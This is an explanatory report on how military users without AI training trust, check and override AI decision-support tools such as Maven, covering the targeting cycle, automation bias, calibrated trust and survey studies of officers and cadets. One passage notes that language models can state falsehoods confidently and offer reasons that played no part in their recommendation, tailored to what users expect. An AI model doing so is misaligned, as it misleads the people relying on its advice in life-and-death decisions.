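# How military users without technical AI training trust, question and override AI decision-support tools

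## AI decision-support tools in the military decision cycle and the people who use them

An AI decision-support system is software that sorts data, identifies objects, or proposes targets or plans, and leaves a person to accept or reject the result. Armed forces use such tools to search drone video for vehicles, combine intelligence reports on one map, match weapons to targets and draft plans. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack targets with no further human action once someone has switched it on. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that only makes recommendations.

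A user is anyone who acts on the tool's output, from the operator at a screen to the commander who approves a strike. Many users have years of training in gunnery, intelligence or staff work but none in how engineers build and test AI models or how the models fail. Most public evidence on how these users behave is American or Israeli. Other armed forces have similar tools but have published much less about the people who use them.

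### The decision cycle

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed the best-known description of military decision-making in briefings during the 1970s and 1980s. In his account, a pilot observes the situation, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. The action changes the situation, and the loop starts again. If one side completes the loop faster, its opponent ends up responding to a situation that has already changed. Armed forces now apply the idea to whole headquarters, and usually add a step for assessing the result.

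Boyd put more weight on orientation than on speed, though most of his readers focus on speed and it is the usual argument for buying AI tools. He stressed orientation because experience and expectation govern what people notice and which options occur to them. A decision-support tool that draws a box round a vehicle helps with observing. If it also labels the vehicle as part of a rocket battery preparing to fire, it has done some of the orienting too, and the person deciding is choosing among things the software has already picked out and interpreted.

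### Targeting and staff planning

Targeting is the process in which a staff chooses targets, ranks them and matches each with a suitable response. The response need not be a bomb; jamming a satellite link counts too. US joint forces run targeting as a cycle of six phases, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff name as follows:

1. End state and commander's objectives. The commander sets out what the operation must achieve.
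2. Target development and prioritization. Analysts study possible targets and what each does for the enemy. A designated authority then validates each one, which means confirming that it serves the objectives and that attacking it would be lawful.
3. Capabilities analysis. The staff estimate which weapons or other means would have the desired effect, and what harm they might do to civilians.
4. Commander's decision and force assignment. The commander approves a ranked list, in whole or in part, and the staff assign units to it.
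5. Mission planning and force execution. The units plan the attack in detail and carry it out.
6. Targeting assessment. The staff judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) distinguishes deliberate targeting, which plans days or weeks ahead, from dynamic targeting, which handles within hours the targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan. The same legal standards apply to both, although a staff may know less about a dynamic target when attacking it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* adds that some dynamic targets allow only minutes, and warns that compressing the decision cycle increases risk because people have less time to coordinate. Software that saves time is therefore most attractive when users have the least time to check it.

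Staffs also plan whole operations, which the US Army does through the military decision-making process. It has seven steps: receiving the mission, analysing it, developing courses of action (alternative plans), war-gaming each one against likely enemy moves, comparing them, obtaining the commander's approval of one, and writing the orders. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, says the process is meant to help commanders and staffs think critically and creatively, and stresses that staffs need time and training to master it. They often lack the time, and another Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, reports that units short of planning time often omit steps, both in training and in real operations. A tool that drafts three courses of action in a minute could give a staff time to war-game them properly, but a tired staff could also take the best-looking draft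 and skip the war game.

### One target, from image to approval

In this example, a drone films a farm track at dusk, where a truck is parked under trees beside a barn. The truck and the software's behaviour are invented, but the steps are those the U.S. Air Force prescribes for dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This sequence is known informally as the kill chain.

In the find step, an object-detection model draws a box round the truck and labels it "rocket launcher", with a confidence score of 0.87. At this stage the truck is only a candidate for further investigation, and an operator watching the video can dismiss the box, zoom in, or send the image to an analyst. The operator can also notice a vehicle that the software has missed, but this is harder because nothing on the screen marks it.

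The fix step must establish what the object is and exactly where it is. The software retrieves a radar image from that morning and a radio signal from 400 metres away, and suggests that both belong to the truck. An analyst can request another pass by a different sensor, compare the scene with older pictures of the farm, or conclude that the truck is carrying irrigation pipes. The analyst should also ask how independent the three pieces of evidence are. If the software searched for a radio signal only because the video model had already reported a launcher, and accepted the nearest one, the signal adds little evidence. Positive identification happens during this step, and the Air Force treats it as crucial to having a valid target.

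Then the truck drives behind a wood, and a truck comes out on the other side. The tracking software keeps the same track number. An operator who doubts that it is the same vehicle can declare the track lost, which sends the team back to the fix step and possibly to the beginning.

The target step can take the longest. The software ranks the truck above two other candidates, based on priorities the commander set beforehand. It also proposes an aircraft and a bomb, and calculates the likely damage to the barn. Staff officers check the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, which records protected places such as hospitals. A legal adviser asks whether anyone lives in the barn and how recent that information is. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, can approve the strike, refuse it, choose another option or ask for more information.

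A strike can still be stopped after it is approved. The engage step requires confirmation that the target is hostile before the order goes out. The U.S. Marine Corps treats validating a target, engaging it and releasing the weapon as separate authorities, which different people may hold. The firing unit must check the weapon's settings and must not fire if they are wrong. The firing unit, the unit that asked for the strike and the staff coordinating the fire can all pause or abort the mission if the weapon or its effects differ from what they expected.

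On paper, then, many people have to review the truck. How much protection that gives depends on whether each of them looks at anything new. An analyst who replays the video checks the detector's output, but an officer who reads "launcher, confirmed" on a summary slide mostly relies on the analyst. The Air Force also advises running steps in parallel to save time, and someone choosing a weapon while the identification is still unconfirmed may come to treat it as settled.

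### What each user sees and decides

| User | Usually sees | Decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Live video or a map, with the software's boxes, labels and alerts | Whether a detection is worth passing on; whether a track still holds |
| Analyst | Images, signals and reports from several sources, and the history of the place | What the object is, where it is, and how certain that is |
| Legal adviser | The target file, the damage estimate, the rules of engagement | What to advise on whether the strike would be lawful |
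| Commander or delegate | A summary, a ranked set of options, the staff's advice | Whether to approve, refuse, delay or ask for more |

The legal adviser, called a judge advocate in US forces, advises on targeting but does not make the decision. The U.S. Air Force states that commanders and operators make the final targeting decisions after hearing legal advice. "Operators" here means the crew of the aircraft or weapon as well as people at screens, and the crew normally holds the authority to engage for attacks already in the daily plan. In a small headquarters, one person may fill two of these roles.

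The table also shows that the commander carries the most responsibility but usually sees the least of the original evidence. By the time a recommendation reaches the commander, a model has turned an image into a label and a staff officer has turned the label into a line in a briefing. A commander without technical training can still ask good questions about that line, but will often have to send someone back down the chain for the answers.

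### Kinds of tool

Targeting staffs used software long before the current AI tools. US forces have a standard program for estimating what a given weapon will do to a given target, and a mandatory one for estimating damage to civilians and their property. Each does a bounded calculation by a fixed method. Newer tools rely on patterns that a model has learned from data, and they take on a wider range of work. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, sorted a sample of them, mostly American, into three groups:

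- Situational awareness: mapping friendly and enemy forces, spotting unusual ship movements, summarising news coverage.
- Planning and execution: selecting artillery targets and pairing them with weapons, planning resupply, generating and criticising courses of action.
- Prediction: forecasting when equipment will break down, giving early warning of an attack, estimating a plan's chance of success.

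These groups differ in how far a user can check the output. A user can look again at a vehicle in an image, and an experienced logistician can tell that a resupply plan sends fuel trucks over a bridge too weak to carry them. But nobody can check a forecast of the enemy's next move until the enemy has moved. Probasco and colleagues therefore ask for extra scrutiny of predictions, except those that rest on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land. They note that commanders receive tactical and operational models even though few of those outside physics have ever been adequately validated.

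Real products seldom fit into just one group. The same platform may display enemy positions, propose targets and estimate outcomes. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have further widened the range of tasks a single tool can attempt. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies units, looks up facts, drafts plans and sends commands to remote vehicles. They worry that users will give such an assistant tasks it has not been tested for. This seems reasonable, since a chat window looks the same whether or not the assistant has been tested on the kind of question being asked.

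### Maven and its users

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main platform of this kind. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Palantir builds the present system. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists object detections from drone video, satellite images, troop records and the state of supply chains among the system's inputs. On its map, yellow outlines mark possible targets, and blue ones mark friendly forces or places that troops must not strike. The target workbench lets users approve or reject targets, rank them and send them to the units that will attack. Another component recommends which aircraft and munitions to use. Maven therefore has a role in nearly every step of the truck example.

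Much of Maven's work is unrelated to strikes. It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, estimates that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Marines also file their routine situation reports through it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

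About 50,000 people used the Maven Smart System in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by late September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, in which Stanley says Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. On October 1 the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves. Terrill explains that until then only certain units had licences, and only on the military's secret-level network.

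Not everyone with permission to use Maven uses it. About 5,500 Marines did so in the month before a conference in August 2026, in a service with roughly 170,000 on active duty. Mazol's figures are round numbers from a conference talk, and they do not separate a supply clerk updating a spreadsheet from an officer approving targets. They do show that Maven has spread far beyond the specialists who first worked with it.

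Other countries have comparable tools. Journalists have reported on three Israeli tools: the Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack; Lavender, which marks individuals as suspected militants; and Where's Daddy, which alerts users when a marked person comes home. Ukraine's forces use Delta, a domestically developed system that puts drone video, satellite images and reports from units on a shared map. NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations. In China, according to Probasco and colleagues, the company StarSee offers commanders a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System", and the armed forces have sought software for battalion and company commanders that includes human-machine teaming, in which people and software share a task.

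Public knowledge of these systems is uneven. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark, uses Project Maven, the Russia-Ukraine war and the Israel-Hamas war as its three main cases, and journalists and researchers have found the most information about these.

### Relying on a tool too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It takes two forms. An analyst may accept the label "rocket launcher" on a truck when a careful look would have shown irrigation pipes, or may miss a real launcher at the edge of the picture because the software drew no box there. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists automation bias among the human weaknesses that users of these tools must understand, especially under stress.

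Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, the analyst might now search every image by eye because the detector once mistook a combine harvester for a launcher. If the analyst working alone misses more launchers than the software does, the mistrust makes the work worse.

Calibrated trust lies between the two. It rises and falls with how reliable the tool is in the current conditions. A detector might do well over open fields at noon and badly under trees at dusk. A user with calibrated trust would accept most of its noon detections after a quick look and ask for confirmation from a second sensor at dusk.

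An override is a user's decision to reject or change what the tool recommends, as when the software ranks a truck as the top target and the commander orders a strike on a radar instead. Overrides can be right or wrong. A unit's officers may override its software often because they are careful or because they are stubborn, and the number of overrides is not enough to tell which without some record of how good the rejected advice was.

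Military users find it hard to calibrate their trust because they usually cannot inspect the model, even though they know the task. The analyst in the example knows what a launcher looks like, how crews hide one and why one might stand beside a barn. But the analyst cannot tell whether the model was trained on any pictures of launchers under trees, whether a score of 0.87 means that 87 in 100 such detections are correct, or whether last week's software update changed either of these. Probasco and colleagues describe the same difficulty at higher levels, among leaders who may not understand how a system works, may not have kept up with the latest developments, or both.

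Some tools include an explanation feature, which displays the basis for a recommendation, such as the source images. The analyst can use it to go back to the picture of the truck and look for the pipes. But the analyst can't learn from the picture how often the detector is wrong at dusk. For that, the analyst needs test results from similar conditions, and enough AI literacy (knowing what AI tools can do and how they fail, without needing to know how to build them) to ask for those results.

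## When a user should follow a recommendation, and what must be known to judge it

Test results from similar conditions matter most when the analyst and the software disagree about the truck. If the analyst sees irrigation pipes but the software has labelled the vehicle a rocket launcher, a short calculation using those results gives the odds that each is right.

Suppose there are only two possible labels, launcher and harmless truck. Working alone, the analyst picks the right one with probability h, and the tool does so with probability t. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the analyst is no likelier to go wrong on the vehicles the tool gets wrong than on any others. A disagreement can then arise in two ways. Either the tool is right and the analyst wrong, with probability t(1 − h), or the analyst is right and the tool wrong, with probability h(1 − t). Given a disagreement,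 the probability that the tool is right is

t(1 − h) / [t(1 − h) + h(1 − t)]

Suppose the analyst's accuracy, h, is 0.77 and the tool's accuracy, t, is 0.90 over open fields at noon. Out of 1,000 vehicles, the tool alone will be right on about 207 and the analyst alone on about 77. The tool is therefore right in 207 of 284 disagreements, a probability of 0.73. At dusk, under trees of a kind that is rare in the model's training data, t drops to 0.60. The tool alone is then right on about 138 vehicles and the analyst alone on about 308, so the probability that the tool is right in a disagreement falls to 0.31. The analyst is now more likely to be right when the two disagree, even though the analyst's skill hasn't changed and the display may look the same.

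If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the formula means that the user should follow either the tool or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate in the conditions at hand. The formula does not include the model's inner workings. An engineer may need to understand them to guess where t will fall, but an analyst can instead use a table of test results by terrain, light and weather.

Sometimes the rule is to let the machine act without correction. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible. But catapult launches are much alike and the Navy has a long record of them, whereas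 a staff looking for launchers in a new theatre has no such record.

Published figures for targeting tools are rare. In 2024 the Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* repeated figures from Bloomberg: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven's AI about 60%, or 30% in snow. These figures are too old to describe Maven today, but they suggest that the tool's accuracy (t) can change a lot with the weather. The soldiers' accuracy (h) may well fall in snow too.

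### When one mistake is much worse than the other

Suppose that striking a real launcher does one unit of good and striking a farmer's truck does ten units of harm. If p is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, a strike is worthwhile only when p exceeds 10(1 − p), which means p must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. The ratio of ten is only illustrative, and the legal tests apply regardless of the result.

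A probability of 0.73 is far too low to recommend a strike, so an analyst who concludes at noon that the software is probably right should still ask for another sensor pass first. Even agreement between the analyst and the tool may not be enough. If both say "launcher", the probability is 0.97 when t is 0.90, but only 0.83 when t is 0.60.

All these strike probabilities assume that half the vehicles are launchers, and that analyst and tool are equally good at recognising both kinds. If only one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the probability that a vehicle is a launcher when both call it one at noon falls from 0.97 to 0.77, because there are more harmless trucks that both can mistake for launchers. At that rate, if the analyst disputes the tool's launcher label, the label is right only 23% of the time. The user therefore needs to know roughly how common the target is, as well as how good the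 tool is.

### Following the right amount of advice, but the wrong advice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They exclude cases where the two agree, because it is impossible to tell whom the person followed. They also separate losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to distinguish cases where it is right from those where it is wrong.

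If the tool is right in 73 of 100 noon disagreements, an analyst who always gives way will be right 73 times. One who gives way 73 times but chooses the occasions at random will be right only about 61 times. An analyst who could spot every error the tool made would also give way 73 times, but would be right all 100 times.

People seem to be poor at telling good AI advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten civilian datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When a person and the AI disagreed, the AI was right about six times in ten. People took its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answer, and the quality of the advice made only a modest difference. Separate experiments with officers and cadets have measured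 how often military users reject correct advice or follow wrong advice.

### Errors that the user and the tool share

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. The same data cast doubt on it, suggesting that some cases are hard for both people and software. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. If errors were independent, the tiebreaker would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Instead, tiebreakers were right in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right and the first person was wrong, and in 47% of those where the AI was wrong and the first person was right.

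The procedure still beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because the AI was right 77% of the time overall. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and a headquarters working quickly might not have one available.

In military work the overlap can be much worse, because the user and the tool often use the same image or intelligence report. Suppose that in ten of every hundred cases both rely on one outdated report and make the same mistake, while the noon figures hold for the other ninety. The probability that they are right when they agree then drops from 0.97 to about 0.84. The user gets no warning in those ten cases, because the tool agrees with them. A new observation from a different sensor might help, but a second analyst who read the same report would not.

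Users can also lose their independence by seeing the AI's output before they have made their own judgement. Guo and colleagues assume that the person can form a prediction before consulting the AI. This is difficult when a map shows the software's outlines as soon as it opens, and an analyst who has already seen the word "launcher" may be partly repeating the tool's judgement.

### Why the screen does not show how reliable the tool is

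Everything so far depends on t, which the display does not show. Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask whether the tool has a clear scope, whether its data can support its conclusions, and how people will understand its output. The answers to these questions cover most of the reasons a tool can be less reliable than it looks.

A model may perform worse when conditions change. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It may do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different, but its output will have the same format. They add that operators can sometimes, but not always, see performance degrade. An analyst who has never seen a correct map of the flood has nothing to compare with the model's map.

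An enemy also tries to lower t. Armed forces hide their most valuable equipment, which is often already rare, so there are few examples for training or testing a model. Some opponents are better than others at avoiding surveillance or planting false signs. A test on vehicles parked in the open may therefore be a poor guide to how a tool performs on the ones that matter most. A tool can also be accurate on average but poor against the one opponent who has studied it.

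Old and missing data are less dramatic problems but probably more common. A unit with bad communications may report its position late, while a single busy sensor can send so much data from one small area that the area looks more important than it is. If the map uses the same symbol for an hour-old position and a two-day-old one, the user cannot tell which is older. Probasco and colleagues recommend asking how often the data is updated, which a user can do without technical training.

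Language models produce false statements in the same confident prose as true ones. They can also supply reasons that played no part in producing the recommendation, and Probasco and colleagues warn that such reasons tend to fit what the user already expects. A staff officer used to judging colleagues by how well they argue may find this particularly hard to guard against.

A user can read a confidence score as the chance that a detection is correct only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of detections with that score that prove correct. Developers can check this by grouping past outputs by score and counting how many in each group were right, and can then correct the scale. A unit could do the same with its own detections if it later learned what was actually there. The correction holds only while conditions stay similar. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical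 safety* (2019), a medical review, warns that a usually reliable model may remain confident when it meets an unfamiliar kind of case, and that a busy clinician may then not question it.

Forecasts pose a harder problem, because some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Probasco and colleagues would rather users read that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators than that there is "a 90% chance of an uprising". The first wording prompts a user to ask how many past cases there were and whether they resemble this one. The researchers cite King Croesus, who destroyed his own empire by attacking Persia after an oracle told him that the attack would destroy a great empire.

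Users who learn a tool's reliability from experience may misjudge it when that reliability changes. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 260 Australian students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that its next answer would be correct. Its accuracy changed without warning, in one condition from 90% to 30%. The students' estimates followed the true figure with a lag and never fully caught up, and the most recent results influenced them heavily.

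The participants were students doing a simple task with immediate, perfect feedback. A targeting staff may wait days to learn whether a detection was right, or never learn. It therefore seems unwise to rely on users' own impressions of the tool. CSET recommends that units share performance figures with data scientists and operations analysts who can test the tool continuously. This would give users a current estimate of t, which they could not produce themselves.

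### Why an accurate tool can make checking worse

A more accurate tool can lead to more mistakes if its user checks it less carefully. Suppose a detector is wrong in 10 of every 100 images, and an alert analyst catches 8 of the errors, so 2 get through. An improved detector is wrong in only 4 of every 100, but the analyst has found so little to correct that they no longer inspect the images closely. They catch only 1 error, so 3 get through.

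The numbers are invented, but researchers have described the mechanism for decades, at first mainly in aviation. Many thought that automation bias arose only when people had several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and found the bias in single tasks too. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automation's answer was hard to verify. Identifying a blurred shape under a tree seems more like diagnosis than like watching a gauge, so an analyst with no other task could still be at risk. Lyell and Coiera caution that the studies reported bias very differently, and that few tested whether it was statistically significant against a control group.

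Related work links the bias to high accuracy. The 2019 medical review reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) also connects the bias with consistently accurate models and heavy mental load. All of these conditions could easily occur together in a military headquarters late in a night shift.

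*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience reduced the drop in accuracy but left it large, which suggests that veteran analysts also need to know how AI fails. However, every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop was due to that good start.

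### Dividing the cases between people and software

If people are bad at checking a tool when it is confident and usually right, an organisation might stop asking them to check those cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this idea on civilian fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). In the first stage, 1,501 Americans judged whether statements were true after seeing a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI.

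That average concealed a useful pattern. When the AI's probability lay between 0.33 and 0.69, people improved on it. When it was closer to 0 or 1, they would have done better simply to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when it was at 0.5. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the confident cases and give people the rest. A second experiment compared five arrangements:

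| Who decides | Does the person see the AI's probability? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Yes | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No | 74.7% |
| People in every case | Yes | 72.3% |
| People in every case | Only as one of three levels | 72.5% |
| People in every case | No | 68.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI improved results, but showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The best division depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, people should still decide about 14% of cases, but that this would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%.

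A study of amateur fact-checkers traced most of the wrongly rejected advice to overconfidence in their own judgement rather than distrust of the AI. Earlier research on professional radiologists found the reverse. Trained image analysts might resemble the radiologists more than the fact-checkers. If so, telling them how good the tool is could help them more than it would help amateurs.

The result does not apply directly to targeting. The fact-checkers' AI had scores calibrated on the same collection of statements, nobody was trying to deceive it, and both kinds of error were equally serious. Letting software approve strikes would also make it more than a decision-support tool. The nearest military equivalent is sorting, where software would discard detections with very low scores and send the doubtful ones to analysts. Even then, a well-camouflaged launcher might get a very low score and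 be discarded.

### Trust, tools and teammates

Accuracy is only one influence on whether people rely on a machine. Reviews that Strickland and colleagues summarise also list the user's personality and expertise, the workload and risk of the situation, and how transparent or human-like the system seems. Some of these have no bearing on whether the tool is right, so they can lead people to trust it more or less than its accuracy justifies.

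Some writers think "trust" is the wrong word because it ordinarily implies a belief in the other party's goodwill and the possibility of betrayal, and software is capable of neither. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, keeps the word but defines trusting an AI system as having positive expectations of its performance, without attributing motives to it. The study distinguishes trust in the system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and in the organisation around it. This distinction matters in practice because an analyst may have good grounds for trusting the detector at noon but none for trusting the week-old troop report on the same map.

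Balis and O'Neill also write of "artificial teammates", whom commanders must be able to work with and to challenge. Armed forces use "human-machine teaming" similarly, and there is a serious argument for the idea. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, point to amateur chess players who, working with computers in 2005, beat both grandmasters and computers playing alone. They hold that people and software form a team to the extent that their exchanges produce decisions that can't be divided into human and machine parts. On this view, researchers who study only whether users accept or reject each recommendation will miss much of the interaction.

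In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), Peter Layton argues that people and machines working together think in a way that neither does alone, and that software's bias towards what can be counted may draw commanders towards wars of attrition. He gives Ukraine's turn to positional fighting in 2023 as a possible example, but concedes that the link can't be proved. His advice that designers should decide deliberately how much weight to give the machine does not depend on that link.

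Critics reply that calling software a teammate creates dangerous expectations, and that designers should present it as a tool, or at most a "supertool". Cohen and colleagues think many of these critics confuse how well the user and the software work together with whether the user sees the software as a person. People may say "please" to a program and still regard it as an object. But Cohen and colleagues accept that the warnings have some basis, since human-like conversation may make people more likely to see an AI system as a teammate. Probasco and colleagues have a similar worry about chat-based assistants, whose language encourages operators to treat them as companions.

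The critics of the word "team" have the better case where users lack technical training. The word does little harm as a description of shared work, but the danger is that soldiers will trust software the way they trust a human teammate. A good sergeant who cannot see through the trees will usually say so, while a detector may give no warning that it is less reliable at dusk. A sergeant who reads maps well can probably read a photograph too, but how well a detector finds trucks is no guide to how well it finds boats. It is still uncertain whether the word itself changes behaviour. Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether people judge an AI system's trustworthiness differently when someone introduces it as a teammate instead of a tool.

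## Survey experiments with officers and cadets

Researchers have studied trust among military users in two main ways. Some ask officers how much they would trust a system with particular features. Others give people a task, offer them advice from an AI or a human analyst, and record whether they change their answers. Surveys are easier to arrange with busy senior officers, but only tasks let researchers observe whether people accept or reject advice. Most of the military participants in these studies have been American.

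### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Many future generals and admirals will come from among these students, most of whom were between 36 and 55 years old. Nearly 100 of them took part and gave more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (2024).

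The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent rates several invented cases whose features the researcher varies at random. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much each one changes the rating on average. Each officer used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate their trust in nine versions of a new AI technology in a large war. The versions differed in nine respects: where the technology operated, its purpose, its precision, how much control people had over it, how many civilians died, how many soldiers it saved, how much it contributed to the mission, who regulated it, and which other country had adopted it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so the midpoint is 0.5.

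Average trust was 0.70 for technologies with maximum precision and 0.59 for moderate precision. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also rated manually operated systems lower than those with shared control, so they did not always prefer more human control. The table shows how much average trust changed when one feature changed and the others varied at random.

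| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: from 0–2 to the highest number | −0.31 |
| Precision: from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation: from none to international | +0.09 |
| Control: from shared to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Purpose: from strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission: from medium to high | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths mattered far more than any other factor in the table. One officer distrusted any system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Neither the technology's domain (ground, air or space) nor its adoption by China or Russia made a clear difference.

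Most of the officers' average trust scores were between 0.58 and 0.70, which suggests mild trust rather than the continuing scepticism that Lushenko concludes. The average fell to 0.47, just below the midpoint, when the civilian toll was highest. Some officers were certainly sceptical. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which comes close to the definition of algorithm aversion, although the officer accepted that AI would be a big part of the future.

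The answers seem reasonably reliable. Lushenko showed each officer one scenario twice, before and after the nine others, and the two ratings agreed 87% of the time. But this was a convenience sample, and Lushenko warned in 2024 that it did not represent the US armed forces, or even the Army and Navy. Lushenko also surveyed the officers only once, so the results can't show how attitudes have changed as officers have come to use these tools.

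### What the officers rated

Lushenko presents these results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. The scenario officers read, however, was about the US Army using a new technology with AI in a large war against an opponent of similar strength. The technology might carry out strikes, relay communications or protect troops, from the ground, the air or space. Most readers would probably picture a drone or a robot, and the scenario doesn't include software advising a commander. In the 2024 commentary, Lushenko described the same survey as a study of how far officers would trust AI-enhanced technologies as partners on the battlefield.

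Lushenko argues that attitudes carry over from one level of war to another, because senior officers are responsible for turning tactical operations into strategy and may judge AI by the same criteria at each level. That is possible, but the survey did not test it. Lushenko suggests that researchers who disagree could repeat the experiment with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

Before rating the technology, the officers read how many civilians it had killed, whereas a commander looking at a proposed target has only an estimate of the harm, often from software. The drop of 0.31 therefore shows that officers disapprove of technology that kills many civilians, but not whether they would notice that a particular recommendation was likely to lead to many civilian deaths.

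The effect of international regulation is another reason to doubt that the ratings measure only expected reliability. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but regulation raised trust by almost as much as maximum precision did. Officers may have taken regulation as a sign of careful testing, but they may also have been rating whether the technology was acceptable. An officer could think a targeting tool is highly accurate and still object to using it without international rules.

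The survey is more useful as a list of conditions that senior officers want met before a new system enters service. An armed force could meet nearly all of these conditions, with a precise tool, a person sharing control and clear regulation, and its analysts could still accept the tool's errors.

### Cadets, and armed forces outside the United States

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly when those systems contributed a lot to the mission. The two groups differ in age, rank and experience, so the comparison cannot show which of these accounts for the difference.

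*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, starts from the common assumption that young military personnel will readily trust AI. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko and Henschke, Sparrow argues that people who grew up with a technology may understand it better, or may have stopped noticing what is wrong with it. Lushenko adds that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they do not trust, because the military leadership regards AI as essential for staying ahead of an adversary. If so, the number of officers who favour buying a tool is a poor estimate of how many will rely on it.

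Adam Henschke, also a philosopher, points out in the same discussion that how much people trust a system does not show whether it deserves that trust. Without a real system of known accuracy, nobody can say whether the cadets' or the senior officers' trust is better calibrated.

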